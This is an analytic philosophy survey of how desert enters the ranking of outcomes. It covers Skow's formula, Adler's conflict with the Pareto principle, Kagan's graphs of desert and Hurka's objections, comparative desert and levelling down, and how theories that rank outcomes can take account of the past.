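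The case is weaker evidence for proportion than it looks, because the first person is also far worse off, with 1 unit of welfare rather than 99. Anyone who gives priority to the badly off would choose her without asking what either person deserves. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because if two people are equally far below their desert levels, the one with the smaller fraction of what she deserves must also have less welfare. So when a test keeps the gaps equal, we can't tell whether we are responding to the fraction or to the welfare.

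### Outcomes that are worse for someone and better for nobody

The Pareto principle says that an outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, so making someone worse off without benefiting anyone cannot improve an outcome. Skow's function satisfies the principle as long as desert levels stay fixed, because the value of an extra unit of welfare, k/(1 + w/d), is always positive. If someone already has a hundred times the welfare he deserves, an extra unit still adds about a hundredth of the value that the first unit would have added.

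Theories with a separate value of fit may not obey it. Malcai and Segev (2024), in *The Imperialism of Desert*, list several simple ways to combine welfare with fit, one of which subtracts the size of the gap from a person's welfare. Add a weight c for the importance of fit, and this becomes

V(w, d) = w − c·|w − d|

Each unit of welfare adds 1 + c to the world's value below the desert level and 1 − c above it. Suppose c is 2 and Bo deserves two units but has five. He contributes 5 − (2 × 3) = −1. If he loses a unit and nobody gains it, he contributes 4 − (2 × 2) = 0, so the formula implies that destroying some of his welfare improves the world.

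A weight below 1 would prevent this here. Arrhenius's second principle makes it harder to prevent, because it requires each extra unit of welfare to reduce fit by more the further Bo is above his desert level. If that reduction grows without limit, as it does when the penalty is the square of the gap, then any positive weight, however small, violates the Pareto principle once Bo is far enough above his desert level.

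In his 2007 paper, Arrhenius mentions a variant that avoids the problem, on which fit no longer matters once people have at least what they deserve. He bases it on need, since justice may require nothing more once everyone's needs are met. The variant is less convincing for desert, because it implies that nothing is wrong when a thief does far better than he should. Some people will accept the violation instead. Anyone who thinks it is bad for the wicked to flourish already thinks an outcome can improve when a wicked person loses something and nobody gains.

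### When desert levels differ between outcomes

A harder conflict arises when the outcomes differ in what people deserve. Adler (2016), in *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, examines the philosopher Richard Arneson's proposal to give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off and to benefits for people who are more deserving. Adler captures the second part in a principle he calls Priority for the More Deserving. Under this principle, if two outcomes differ only in that two people swap welfare levels, the outcome that gives the more deserving person the higher level is better.

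This seems hard to deny, but it conflicts with another part of the Pareto principle, on which two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Take the two histories of Ann and Bo, and suppose the ten units are divided either eight for Ann and two for Bo, or the reverse. By the Pareto principle, each division is just as good if Ann worked as if Bo did, because neither person's welfare depends on who worked. So if one division is better than the other in the first history, it must be better in the second too. But under Priority for the More Deserving, the first division is better if Ann worked and the second is better if Bo did.

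Adler shows that, given two further assumptions, the conflict remains even if we give up this part of the Pareto principle and keep only the part about outcomes that are worse for someone. The first assumption is that a small enough change in welfare never overturns a ranking. The second is that exchanging two people's welfare and desert together leaves an outcome equally good.

1. Bo worked and deserves eight, but has two. Ann deserves two, but has eight.
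2. Swapping their welfare gives Bo eight and Ann two, which is better by Priority for the More Deserving.
3. Taking a tenth of a unit from each leaves Bo with 7.9 and Ann with 1.9. This is still better than the first outcome. (If a tenth is too much, take less.)
4. Now exchange the two people completely. Ann worked, deserves eight and has 7.9. Bo deserves two and has 1.9. This is exactly as good as the third outcome, and therefore better than the first.

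Yet Ann had eight in the first outcome and Bo had two, so both of them are worse off in the last.

Adler also gives a numerical example, in which each person's value is her desert multiplied by the square root of her welfare. Sofia has 100 units of welfare and a desert of 2, and Gabriel has 25 units and a desert of 3. If they instead have 98 and 24 units, with deserts of 3 and 2, both have less welfare, but total value rises from 35 to 39.5. Skow's function also rises with these numbers, from 16.1 to 17.2. The published version of the argument, Adler (2017) in *Prioritarianism*, notes that the conflict has implications for forms of utilitarianism that take account of desert, including Feldman's, but does not work them out.

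One option is to apply the rule only where no conflict arises. Adler objects that whether one outcome was better than another would then depend on which other outcomes were available, even though nothing about the two had changed. Another option is to use desert only to break ties. That would satisfy the part of the Pareto principle about losses, but desert would count for almost nothing, because a benefit to an idler would always outrank a slightly smaller one to an equally well-off person who had worked.

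Adler also considers counting desert as part of a person's well-being. If being deserving raises well-being, then of two people who are otherwise equally well off, the more deserving is better off, and a theory that favours the worse off will favour the less deserving one. If being deserving lowers well-being, then making people less deserving benefits them. Adler finds both results unacceptable and concludes that people's desert should not affect the strength of their claims.

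A defender of desert can reply more simply by rejecting the Pareto principle for outcomes that differ in what people deserve. In the argument's first outcome, the person who did the work gets two units and the other gets eight. In the last outcome, the person who had eight is the one who did the work, and gets 7.9. Anyone who believes in desert should be willing to say that the last outcome is better, even though each person gets a tenth of a unit less. Ross's two universes raise the same issue. If each person is as happy in one as in the other, and only their characters differ, the Pareto principle implies, contrary to Ross, that neither universe is better.

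Adler defends the principle by tying it to a conception of justice in which whether one outcome is more just than another depends entirely on how they compare from each person's point of view. If two outcomes are equally good from everyone's point of view, neither can be more just. This defense is persuasive if justice is about what individuals can claim for themselves. But in the 2016 version Adler allows that morality may also contain impersonal considerations, and that desert could be one of them. A theory that ranks outcomes by their overall value can count desert as such a consideration, but it will then sometimes favor an outcome that is worse for everybody.

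### One value or two

Skarsaune divides these theories into two kinds. In Feldman's, Carlson's and Skow's theories, desert modifies how much a person's welfare contributes. In Hurka's and Kagan's, and in the one Arrhenius develops, getting what one deserves is a further good added to welfare. Hurka's objection about deserved pain applies only to the first kind. The second kind also allows a fuller evaluation of a case in which someone deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets one. The person's pleasure is good and the mismatch is bad, whereas for Feldman the combination is simply bad. Arrhenius suggests that Feldman could deny that the person's pleasure by itself has any value for us to respond to.

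Arrhenius thinks that the number of values matters less than the shape of the formula, because subtraction turns one value into two. Subtract a person's welfare from whatever she counts for, and call the remainder the value of fit. Skow's function shows how well this can work. Set k to 2, which doubles every value and so leaves every ranking as it was. The remainder is then

2d·ln[(e/2)(1 + w/d)] − w

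and its slope is (d − w)/(d + w). This is positive when a person has less than she deserves, zero when she has exactly what she deserves, and negative when she has more. The remainder therefore peaks at exact desert, as a value of fit should. It falls a little more slowly above the desert level than below it, so it breaks the symmetry in Arrhenius's first principle, but otherwise it behaves much as he requires.

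Skow's theory thus ranks outcomes the same way as a theory that adds welfare and fit. Hurka's objection may still be right about how we should feel when a criminal suffers, but it gives no reason to prefer a different outcome.

The choice between one value and two affects how a theory treats those who are not candidates for desert, such as babies and many animals. If welfare and fit are separate values, their welfare still counts even though fit doesn't apply to them. If desert instead modifies the value of welfare, the theory needs a desert level for them, and zero is a bad choice. On Skow's function with k = 1, ten units of pleasure for someone who deserves a hundredth of a unit are worth about 0.07, and that value approaches zero as her desert does. A baby's happiness is surely worth more than that, so the theory needs a separate rule for babies.

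### Whether desert leaves room for equality and utility

Malcai and Segev argue for what they call pluralism, the view that desert is one value among several. On the opposing view, monism, desert displaces the other values wherever it applies, so inequality is bad only when it is undeserved, and extra welfare is good only if the recipient has less than she deserves. One of their arguments for pluralism concerns babies, who don't deserve anything. There is still a reason to make a baby happier, and to share scarce resources equally among babies. It would be odd if welfare and equality were good in themselves in these cases but stopped mattering as soon as desert applied.

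Malcai and Segev think that many of our judgments fit monism, even though it sounds extreme. Suppose one worker puts in 100 hours in a month and another puts in 200 at the same task. The first deserves less, and he can hardly claim somewhat more than he deserves for the sake of equality. Retributivists usually call themselves pluralists, yet when a murderer gets the punishment he deserves, they don't normally treat his suffering as something bad that the punishment has to outweigh.

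Kagan appeals to desert to argue against equality and against priority for the worse off. Suppose a sinner has more than he deserves, and a saint has less than she deserves but is still better off than the sinner. Kagan thinks we have no reason to help the sinner first, even though he is worse off. Kagan still treats total welfare as a separate value. Malcai and Segev doubt that he can keep it while rejecting equality and priority. If total welfare rises by a tenth and the whole increase goes to a sinner who already had too much, it is hard to see what has improved. Skow's function is pluralist here because it always gives the increase some value.

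Their main argument against monism is a case they call the Desert Monster. Two decent people each have 500 units of welfare and deserve 500. One of them starts doing good deeds that produce no extra welfare for anyone to share, such as feeding starving sea turtles, and each deed adds ten units to what she deserves. After the first deed, we should move five units from the other person to her, so that both are five short of what they deserve. If she continues until she deserves 1,500, making their shortfalls equal means giving her all 1,000 units and leaving him with nothing. He has done nothing wrong, and most people will feel that his being so badly off should count for something.

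Carlson's formula gives this result because its growing penalty favours equal shortfalls. Skow's formula does better at first, giving proportional shares of 750 and 250, which some may find fair. But if she goes on until she deserves 9,500, his share falls to 50 units, and it approaches zero as she continues. Malcai and Segev conclude that monism leads to results like this, that pluralism implies a reason to give people more than they deserve, and that there is no easy way to avoid both problems.

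Malcai and Segev consider one way out, a ceiling on desert beyond which further good deeds earn nothing, but reject it as arbitrary and contrary to the idea that people who do more deserve more. But desert can have an upper limit without any deed going unrewarded. Suppose the first deed adds fifty units to what she deserves, and every later deed adds half as much as the one before. She always deserves more for doing more, but never as much as 600 units, and proportional sharing leaves the other person with at least 454. Malcai and Segev would reply that the hundredth turtle is worth as much as the first and should earn as much. They may be right, but they would need an account of how deeds translate into amounts of deserved welfare, which Arrhenius found missing from all of these theories.

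## Kagan's graphs of desert

The philosopher Shelly Kagan asks how good or bad it is when someone has more or less welfare than she deserves. He assumes that more virtuous people deserve more welfare, using "virtue" as a placeholder for whatever the right desert base turns out to be, and sets aside how deeds translate into amounts of deserved welfare. He introduces his graphs of desert in a 2005 lecture, *The Geometry of Desert*, and published a book with the same title in 2012. Hurka counts 203 graphs in the book in his review, *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan*.

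### From a straight line to a mountain

A factory explosion leaves two workers, Amos and Boris, in equal pain, and you have one dose of painkiller. If neither is to blame, you might as well flip a coin. If Boris negligently caused the explosion, most people would give the dose to Amos. Kagan calls this idea "fault forfeits first," a phrase he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The principle doesn't settle what to do with a second dose.

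You could make the idea precise by multiplying each person's gains by a number that falls as their guilt rises. Suppose Larry's multiplier is 0.8, and Tom, who is guiltier, has 0.6. Ten units of welfare for Larry count as 8, while fifteen for Tom count as 9, so you should help Tom if those are the options. Each multiplier is the slope of a straight line through the origin on a graph with a person's welfare on the horizontal axis and value from the standpoint of desert on the vertical axis.

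Straight lines don't work for people who deserve to suffer. Kagan's example is Dorian, who is so vicious that his multiplier is −0.3. His line rises to the left without limit, so more suffering is always better. Even people who believe in punishment should reject that, because at some point Dorian has suffered enough and more suffering makes things worse. His line therefore needs a peak. Kagan thinks the line also has a peak for people who deserve happiness, because having more than you deserve is less than ideal too.

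The result looks like a mountain. If w is a person's welfare and d is what she deserves, a mountain with straight sides has the formula

G(w) = h − a(d − w) if w ≤ d

G(w) = h − b(w − d) if w > d

Here h is the height of the peak, a is the steepness of the left side, where a person has less than she deserves, and b is the steepness of the right side, where she has more. Suppose Ann deserves eight units, h is 10 and both slopes are 1. Having eight units is then worth 10, having five is worth 7, and having ten is worth 8.

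G measures only the value that comes from desert, and a theory that also values welfare would add the value of welfare separately. Feit and Kershnar use their vertical axis for the value of welfare after adjusting it for desert, and their curve for a deserving person has no peak. The slope suddenly drops at her desert level, but the curve keeps rising towards a ceiling it never reaches. One of them thinks that part of this rise is just the ordinary value of welfare, and the other doesn't. So they disagree with Kagan partly about what the axis measures, and partly about whether anything is wrong, as far as desert goes, when a decent person does better than she deserves. Kagan is inclined to say yes, "perhaps somewhat cynically," though he mentions that the right side of his graph might level off for someone virtuous enough.

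A sharp peak also implies that people deserve an exact amount. In *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic*, Hurka doubts this about punishment. He thinks that even if we knew every detail of a crime, we could at best name a range of sentences, such as one to two years in prison, with none of them more deserved than the others. A mountain with a flat top would represent this.

### Where the peaks lie

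In Kagan's terms, retributivists believe that sufficiently vicious people deserve to suffer, so some peaks lie to the left of zero. Moderates believe that nobody deserves to suffer, so every peak lies at zero or to the right of it. Suppose Boris caused the explosion on purpose, to hurt Amos, and there is enough painkiller for both. A moderate will treat them both, while a retributivist may think it better to leave Boris in pain if he is vicious enough. Moderates can still accept that people sometimes have more than they deserve. If a thief deserves five units and has twenty, a moderate can think that, as far as desert goes, it would be better if he had only five.

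Virtue moves a person's peak to the right and vice moves it to the left, but we also need a baseline, the amount deserved by someone with no record either way. Kagan expects moderates and many retributivists to put it above zero. Feldman's 100 units for simply being a person is a baseline of this kind. Someone who thinks we all inherit sin might put the baseline below zero.

The baseline matters a great deal to moderates. If it is zero, they cannot move the peaks of vicious people to the left, so a petty thief and a murderer both deserve zero, though their mountains could still have different slopes. If it is 50, the thief might deserve 45 and the murderer 2.

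A positive baseline also means that someone who has done nothing still deserves something. Feit and Kershnar hold that it is neither good nor bad for someone who deserves nothing to get nothing, and that only such a person's curve passes through the origin. With a baseline of 50, a newborn deserves 50 and would come to deserve nothing only after a fair amount of bad behaviour.

### Slopes and heights

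With straight sides, an extra unit of well-being does as much good for someone just below her peak as for someone far below it. Kagan, like Arrhenius, thinks it should do more good when the gap is larger. He therefore prefers sides that get steeper further from the peak, a view he calls curved desert. He still draws straight sides because they are easier to read.

Curved sides can favour the less deserving of two people, as Weber explains in *Should Desert Replace Equality?*. Suppose the badness of a shortfall is the square of its size. For someone who deserves ten units and has two, the badness is 64, and one more unit reduces it by 15. For someone who deserves twenty and has eighteen, the badness is 4, and one more unit reduces it by only 3. The person who deserves ten has what Kagan calls greater specific desert, meaning that helping him does more good from the standpoint of desert in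 this particular case.

Kagan mostly draws the peaks equally high, which implies that it is just as good for someone who deserves little to get what they deserve as it is for someone who deserves a lot. He describes two alternatives. In one, every peak is at zero, because getting what you deserve only removes something bad. In the other, a peak is higher the more happiness or suffering the person deserves, so a line joining the peaks makes a V with its point at zero.

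Hurka is drawn to higher peaks for the more virtuous. If you could give either Nelson Mandela or someone slightly virtuous the happiness he deserves, Hurka thinks it would be better, in terms of desert alone, to give it to Mandela. But this result doesn't require a higher peak. Suppose Mandela deserves 100 units of happiness and the other man deserves 10, both have none, and all the slopes are 1. Bringing Mandela up to his peak adds 100 units of value, while bringing the other man up to his adds 10. This is true even if the peaks are equally high, because Mandela starts much further below his.

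The heights of the peaks make no difference to how we should divide welfare when the people and their desert levels are fixed. Raising someone's whole mountain by 50 adds 50 to every option, so it doesn't change how the options rank. Heights matter when a choice affects who exists or what they deserve. If the peaks are above zero, adding a vicious person who suffers as he deserves improves the world as far as desert goes, much as in Feldman's theory. If the peaks are at zero, adding him doesn't change the value from desert.

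### Bell motion

Suppose you can give either a saint or a sinner exactly what they deserve, but the other will end up ten units short. If everyone's left side is equally steep, it doesn't matter which you choose. Kagan thinks it is clearly better for the sinner to fall short, so the saint's left side must be steeper. If one of them has to end up with ten units too many, he thinks it should be the saint, so the saint's right side must be gentler. Weber describes another of Kagan's cases, in which the saint and the sinner are equally far below their peaks and the sinner is worse off. Kagan's intuition is that the saint has the stronger claim to help, and a steeper left side for the saint would explain this too.

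As people get more virtuous, the left side of the mountain steepens and the right side flattens, like a bell swinging to the right from a fixed peak. Kagan calls this bell motion. The example below illustrates it with made-up slopes.

| | Left slope | Right slope | Loss from ten units too few | Loss from ten units too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | 1.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Sinner | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 15 |

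Hurka objects to what this implies about punishment. For someone who deserves to suffer, being on the left side of the mountain means suffering more than he deserves. If the sinner in the table deserves −50, putting him at −60 lowers desert value by 5, while putting him at −40 lowers it by 15. Even −75, 25 units too much suffering, lowers it by only 12.5. For a still more wicked person the left side is flatter, and punishing him too much is hardly bad at all. Hurka thinks many people will say the opposite, that it is more unjust to punish even a bad person too much than to punish him too little. Kagan might reply that we are reacting to the badness of suffering in general, which the vertical axis leaves out, but Hurka expects many people to insist that their view is about justice.

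Hurka's objection is a good one against the mountains as Kagan draws them, but bell motion can survive it. Kagan's argument compares the sinner's slopes with the saint's, so it requires the sinner's left slope to be gentler than the saint's left slope, but not gentler than the sinner's own right slope. Suppose the saint's slopes are 3 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and the sinner's are 2 and 1.5. It is still better to shortchange the sinner than the saint, and better to overcompensate the saint than the sinner. But now ten units of excess punishment for the sinner reduce value by 20, while ten units too few reduce it by 15. Kagan acknowledges that he has said very little about how fast the mountains should swing, and Hurka's objection is a reason to limit the swing.

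Hurka also compares Kagan's graphs with the older idea that happiness should be proportional to virtue. He says the graphs favour proportional shares only if the sides are curved, someone who deserves twice as much has a peak twice as high, and all the mountains have the same shape, differing only in size. (The fit part of Skow's function meets all three conditions.) The last condition rules out bell motion. Suppose a shortfall lowers value by its square divided by the person's desert level. Being ten units short then lowers value by 5 for someone who deserves 20 but only by 1 for a saint who deserves 100, so if one of them must be ten units short, it should be the saint.

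Hurka isn't sure whether the proportional view or Kagan's is more intuitive. Arrhenius's choice between someone who has one of the two units they deserve and someone who has 99 of 100 seems to support the proportional view. Kagan's choice between the saint and the sinner seems to support bell motion. In both cases, we choose which of two people to leave a fixed amount short. But Arrhenius gives us numbers, which draw attention to the fraction each person has, while Kagan tells us about their characters. It would be unwise to put much weight on either intuition until someone explains why the description should matter.

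### Ratios between people

So far, each person's mountain has depended only on what she has and what she deserves. This is noncomparative desert. Kagan thinks there is also comparative desert, which concerns how well the pattern of welfare across people matches the pattern of their desert. Suppose Bertha is far more virtuous than Alfred and has exactly what she deserves. Alfred has more than either of them deserves, and you can't change that. Giving Bertha more would take her past her peak, but there still seems to be a reason to do it, because she deserves to be better off than Alfred.

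Comparative desert can hardly be the only kind. As Malcai and Segev point out, it does not apply in a world with one inhabitant, so it gives no reason to prefer that a lone saint flourish rather than suffer. It also gives no reason to prefer that two good people flourish rather than suffer, as long as the difference in their well-being is the right one.

The most familiar account of comparative desert is the ratio view, which holds that people's welfare should be in the same ratio as what they deserve. If A deserves 10 units and B deserves 20, B should have twice as much as A, whether that means 3 and 6 or 150 and 300. Kagan rejects this view because of cases where the amounts are negative, as with pain, or zero.

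Hurka reports a case from the book in which A is twice as virtuous as B, and B is suffering ten units of pain that nobody can relieve. To preserve the ratio, A would have to suffer twenty. In another case, A deserves nothing and has nothing, and B deserves ten. A should have zero times what B has, and this is true of A however much B has, so comparative desert is perfectly satisfied whether B has ten units, a million, or ten units of pain.

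In the remaining case, A is vicious and deserves −10, while B is virtuous and deserves 20. A has only −5, half the suffering he deserves, so the ratio view implies that B should have 10, half the happiness she deserves. Kagan calls this absurd. If a vicious person is doing better than he should, that can't be a reason to make a virtuous person do worse than she should.

### Equal losses

Kagan's alternative, which Alastair Norcross and Kyle Stanford suggested to him independently, uses the mountains. Measure how far each person has dropped from her own peak in value, not in welfare. Comparative desert is perfectly satisfied when everyone's drop is the same size and everyone is on the same side, with either too little or too much. He calls this the Y gap view, after the vertical axis. If all the slopes are 1, it gives these results in the three cases:

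| Case | Ratio view | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|
| A deserves 20. B deserves 10 and is stuck at −10. | A should have −20 | A should have 0 |
| A deserves 0 and has 0. B deserves 10. | B can have anything | B should have 10 |
| A deserves −10 and has −5. B deserves 20. | B should have 10 | B should have 25 |

Bell motion would raise the 0 and the 25, since it favours the more virtuous person in both cases. These results are clearly better than those of the ratio view, although the 0 is still harsh. A deserves twenty units of happiness, but because someone else is in pain, comparative desert is perfectly satisfied only if she has none.

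Hurka argues that equal losses can favour the virtuous too much. Suppose A deserves ten units and B, who is five times as virtuous, deserves fifty. Both have slopes of 1, and A is stuck with half of what she deserves.

1. A has five units, so she is five short and has lost 5 in value.
2. B should also lose 5, which puts him five units short.
3. B should therefore have 45 units, which is 90 percent of what he deserves and nine times as much as A has.

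Anyone who believes in proportion would say that B should have 25, since A has only half of what she deserves.

Hurka introduces the case by supposing that more virtuous people have higher peaks, but the height doesn't affect the result, because each person's loss is measured from his or her own peak. With slopes of 1, B should have 45 units, because a missing unit reduces value by the same amount for both people even though B deserves five times as much. Bell motion makes B's left side steeper than A's, so he should then have even more than 45. Curved sides can lower B's share a little. If the loss in value is the square of the shortfall divided by the desert level, B should have about 39 units, which is still nearly eight times as much as A.

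In *Similar Offense*, his chapter on equal losses, Kagan (2012) also introduces a percentage version of the rule. If this version equalises the fraction of the peak's height that each person loses, it gives the proportional answer here. With peaks of 10 and 50, A has lost half, so B should also lose half and have 25 units. This version works only when peaks are above zero. If getting what you deserve only removes something bad, every peak is at zero, so there is no height to take a percentage of.

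Hurka also objects that, on Kagan's account, you can't value comparative desert without accepting noncomparative desert, which supplies the mountains, though Aristotle seems to have valued only the comparative kind. He adds that the two kinds can conflict over how to divide a fixed total. Suppose A and B, who deserve ten and fifty units, have fifty to share, and a shortfall again reduces value by its square divided by the desert level. Noncomparative desert favours giving each of them five-sixths of what they deserve, or 8.3 and 41.7 units. Comparative desert favours equal losses of value, which requires giving them 6.9 and 43.1. If comparative desert followed the ratio view instead, both kinds would favour 8.3 and 41.7. Kagan needn't be troubled by this, since he already accepts that the two kinds conflict in Bertha's case.

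### Repairing the ratio view

If A is twice as virtuous as B, their welfare is in the right ratio when A has 20 and B has 10, but also when A has −20 and B has −10. Kagan assumes that a defender of the ratio view must approve of both. Hurka replies that the defender can regard A's suffering twice as much as B as the worst possible division. Someone who deliberately brought it about would be treating virtue as a reason to make people suffer.

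Hurka plots this on another graph in *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic*, with A's welfare on one axis and B's on the other. The divisions in which A is happy and B is half as happy lie on a ray from the origin, and he gives them all a value of 5. Those in which A suffers and B suffers half as much lie on the opposite ray, and all have a value of −10. The value of any other division depends on the angle between its ray and the best one.

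This removes the recommendation that A suffer because B is suffering. It also helps when A deserves nothing and has nothing, since B's being in pain now counts as the worst outcome. But ten units and a million units for B still lie on the same best ray, so only noncomparative desert can explain why a million is too much. Hurka suggests in his review that the ratio view could have no ideal division for a vicious A and a virtuous B. He doubts that anyone wants to proportion Mandela's happiness to the suffering of Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator. Accepting his suggestion means giving up what Kagan calls optimism, the assumption that whatever one person has, we can satisfy comparative desert perfectly by adjusting what the other has.

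Ranking divisions by angle creates a new problem. Suppose B is stuck at −10. The worst level for A, who is twice as virtuous, is −20. Moving A to −40 puts the division on a ray slightly closer to the best one, so it counts as an improvement. (If value changes evenly with the angle, the division's value rises from −10 to about −9.) But A was already suffering more than B despite being more virtuous, so doubling her suffering shouldn't count as a comparative improvement, even though it is also worse in terms of noncomparative desert.

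### Levelling down

Both accounts of comparative desert sometimes favour making one person worse off without helping anyone else, which philosophers call levelling down. Feit and Kershnar reject comparative desert for this reason. In their example, two saints, Sebastian and Thomas, each deserve 20 units, but Sebastian has 8 and Thomas has 4. If comparative desert matters, then lowering Sebastian to 4 makes things better in one respect, because two equally deserving people are now equally well off. Feit and Kershnar deny this, but Hurka accepts it, even if the change is bad overall.

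Feit and Kershnar then suppose the saints are stranded for life on separate islands, and Sebastian falls from 8 to 4 because he loses part of his hand to an infection. If comparative desert had value, Sebastian's loss would be worse if Thomas had never existed, because no gain in comparative desert would partly make up for it. They think it would be no worse.

This argument is better than an appeal to the general principle behind many levelling-down objections. Weber describes that principle as the claim that a situation can improve in some way only if someone is better off in some way. Believers in noncomparative desert can seldom accept it, for the same reason that many of them reject the Pareto principle.

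Hurka's best case for comparative desert is the death penalty. Suppose a state executes all the black murderers who deserve to die but only some of the white ones. Something seems wrong here beyond some white murderers escaping what they deserve. Feit and Kershnar reply that we are responding to the racism, and to the harm it does when people notice it. They imagine juries that, without anyone noticing, sentence good-looking murderers to death more often than ugly ones. They find this pattern a much weaker reason to abolish the death penalty.

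Comparative desert still has some support, even if it is much weaker. If a good-looking murderer learned that a court had spared his ugly accomplice for the same crime, he would seem to have a complaint, even if he deserved his sentence. One difference from the islands case is that a single legal system decides what happens to both murderers, whereas nobody decides what happens to Sebastian and Thomas. Perhaps comparative desert applies only when the same person or institution is responsible for how several people fare. This would explain both intuitions, but comparative desert would then look more like a rule about treating people fairly than, as Kagan understands it, part of what makes an outcome good.

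### How much the graphs settle

The graphs settle few of these disputes. In the lecture, Kagan doesn't choose a height for the peaks, a speed for bell motion, or a rule for weighing comparative against noncomparative desert. Hurka notes that in the book, too, Kagan is often more interested in displaying options than in deciding between them. This is a fair criticism if the graphs are supposed to provide answers. Drawing a gentle slope on the left side of the sinner's graph represents the view that his shortfall matters less, but doesn't justify it. A single peak also hides the difference between an uneventful life and one that mixed great kindness with great cruelty.

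Hurka's own verdict is much more favourable. He calls the book "an analytical tour de force," and Skow (2014), in his review *Kagan, Shelly. The Geometry of Desert*, likewise describes Kagan as exploring a large area that philosophers had left unexplored. Hurka also sees indirect evidence that desert has value, since otherwise choices about its structure would not engage us. That goes too far, because people can argue with equal interest about the details of a religion they don't believe in. But Hurka also argues that graphs are useful because anyone who draws one has to decide exactly where each line goes, and bell motion supports this. Kagan's judgments about the saint and the sinner seem harmless in words, but when you extend the sinner's line to the left of his peak, you have to decide how bad it is to punish him too much.

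## How a theory that ranks outcomes can take account of the past

Kagan's mountains and Skow's function both need a desert level for each person, and most desert levels depend on things the person has already done. Many philosophers have assumed that consequentialists cannot use this information, because consequentialism is purely forward-looking.

Vallentyne argued in *Teleology, Consequentialism, and the Past* (1988) that a theory that judges acts by their outcomes can take account of promises made and wrongs done, contrary to what people usually suppose. On the theories he considered, an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. This condition specifies how permissibility depends on goodness, but leaves open what goodness depends on. If the goodness of an outcome depends partly on what people did earlier, then so does the permissibility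 of the act that leads to it. Utilitarianism ignores the past because of its view about what is good, which a consequentialist need not share.

### Narrow and broad outcomes

Vallentyne's argument works only if an outcome's goodness can depend on earlier events. A narrow outcome contains only what the act causes, while a broad outcome contains everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including what has already happened, and so is a whole history. A narrow outcome leaves out whether the act keeps a promise, whether the agent had a virtuous motive, and whether the act compensates the victim of a past injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, utilitarians tend to think of outcomes narrowly because they care only about pleasure and pain, but the broad view is now standard.

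If Ann gets eight units and Bo gets two, the narrow outcome is the same whoever did the work, but the broad outcome also includes who did it. A theory that ranks broad outcomes can therefore prefer 8/2 to 2/8 if Ann did the work, and 2/8 to 8/2 if Bo did.

On a common definition of consequentialism, nothing that happens before an act can affect whether it is right, so a theory with broad outcomes doesn't count as consequentialist. Whether it counts is mostly a question about words. The theory keeps the thought that gives consequentialism much of its appeal, which is that it can't be wrong to do what makes the world best.

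Philosophers have used broad outcomes to accommodate more than desert. They "consequentialize" a rival moral theory by finding a ranking of outcomes on which doing what is best gives the same verdicts as the rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the view that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. If outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment rank below those in which she doesn't, a consequentialist can agree that lying and murder are wrong. Some philosophers object that the new theory gives the wrong explanation of why lying is wrong, even if it gets the verdict right.

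Some moral views need more than a broad outcome. Most people think Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking one each. If a broken promise simply makes the world worse, one is better than two, so consequentializers usually give Abe a separate ranking, in which his own promises matter more than other people's. Desert-adjusted theories need only one ranking for everybody. They imply that you should give Ann too little if that were the only way to stop two other people from shortchanging workers exactly like her.

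### When the past cancels out

All your options share the same past, so a past event can affect your choice only if it changes how the possible futures compare. Adopting broad outcomes does not by itself ensure that it will.

Write h for the past up to the moment of choice, f for a possible future, and V(h, f) for the value of the history they form together. Suppose this value is a term for the past plus a term for the future:

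V(h, f) = P(h) + F(f)

Now compare two futures that could follow the same past:

V(h, f₁) − V(h, f₂) = [P(h) + F(f₁)] − [P(h) + F(f₂)] = F(f₁) − F(f₂)

If total utilitarianism counts all the welfare there has ever been, past welfare cancels out when we compare the outcomes of today's choices. The pain of a Roman slave makes the history of the world worse, but by the same amount whatever you do today. A utilitarian can therefore switch from narrow outcomes to broad ones, which include the past, without changing any verdict.

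The converse also holds. Suppose the past never changes how much better one future is than another. Choose any past h₀ and any future f₀ as reference points. Then V(h, f) − V(h, f₀) must equal V(h₀, f) − V(h₀, f₀), and rearranging gives

V(h, f) = V(h, f₀) + [V(h₀, f) − V(h₀, f₀)]

The first term depends only on the past and the bracket depends only on the future, so value is a sum of the kind just described. A theory that lets the past affect choices must therefore include an interaction, in which the value a future adds depends on the past it follows. Some interactions still do not change any choice. For example, if a good past doubled the value of every future, the differences in value between futures would grow but their ranking would stay the same.

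G. E. Moore allowed for such interactions in 1903, when he argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Desert is a good example. Ann's work may have some value, and so do her eight units of welfare, but the fact that the welfare goes to the person who did the work adds further value.

Skow's function contains an interaction of this kind. With k set to 1, the totals for Ann and Bo are:

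| | Ann 8, Bo 2 | Ann 2, Bo 8 | Advantage of 8/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann did the work | 10.00 | 8.07 | 1.93 |
| Bo did the work | 8.07 | 10.00 | −1.93 |

The number in the last column changes sign, so which division is better depends on the past. If value were a past term plus a future term, that number would be the same in both rows. It changes because desert affects how much extra welfare is worth. If Ann and Bo have five units each, a little more welfare is worth about 0.62 per unit for whoever did the work and 0.29 for the other.

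The function also has a part that does cancel out. It is equal to

V(w, d) = k·d·(1 − ln 2) + k·d·ln(1 + w/d)

and the first term, about 0.31 times a person's desert, does not depend on her welfare at all. This is the value that, as Skarsaune noticed, the function seems to place on being deserving. When the deeds are over and your choice can't affect what anyone deserves, this term adds the same amount to every option. A theory that valued only welfare and deservingness, say w + d, would consist entirely of terms that don't interact. It would count a world as better for having hard workers in it, but would give no reason to pay them more than anyone else.

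An interaction also makes the past worth investigating. Suppose you think Ann and Bo are equally likely to have done the work. Your best option is an equal split, which is worth 9.46 whoever worked, while giving eight units to one and two to the other has an expected value of 9.04. If a witness could tell you who worked, you could get the full 10, so her testimony is worth up to 0.54, though it would be worth nothing to a total utilitarian.

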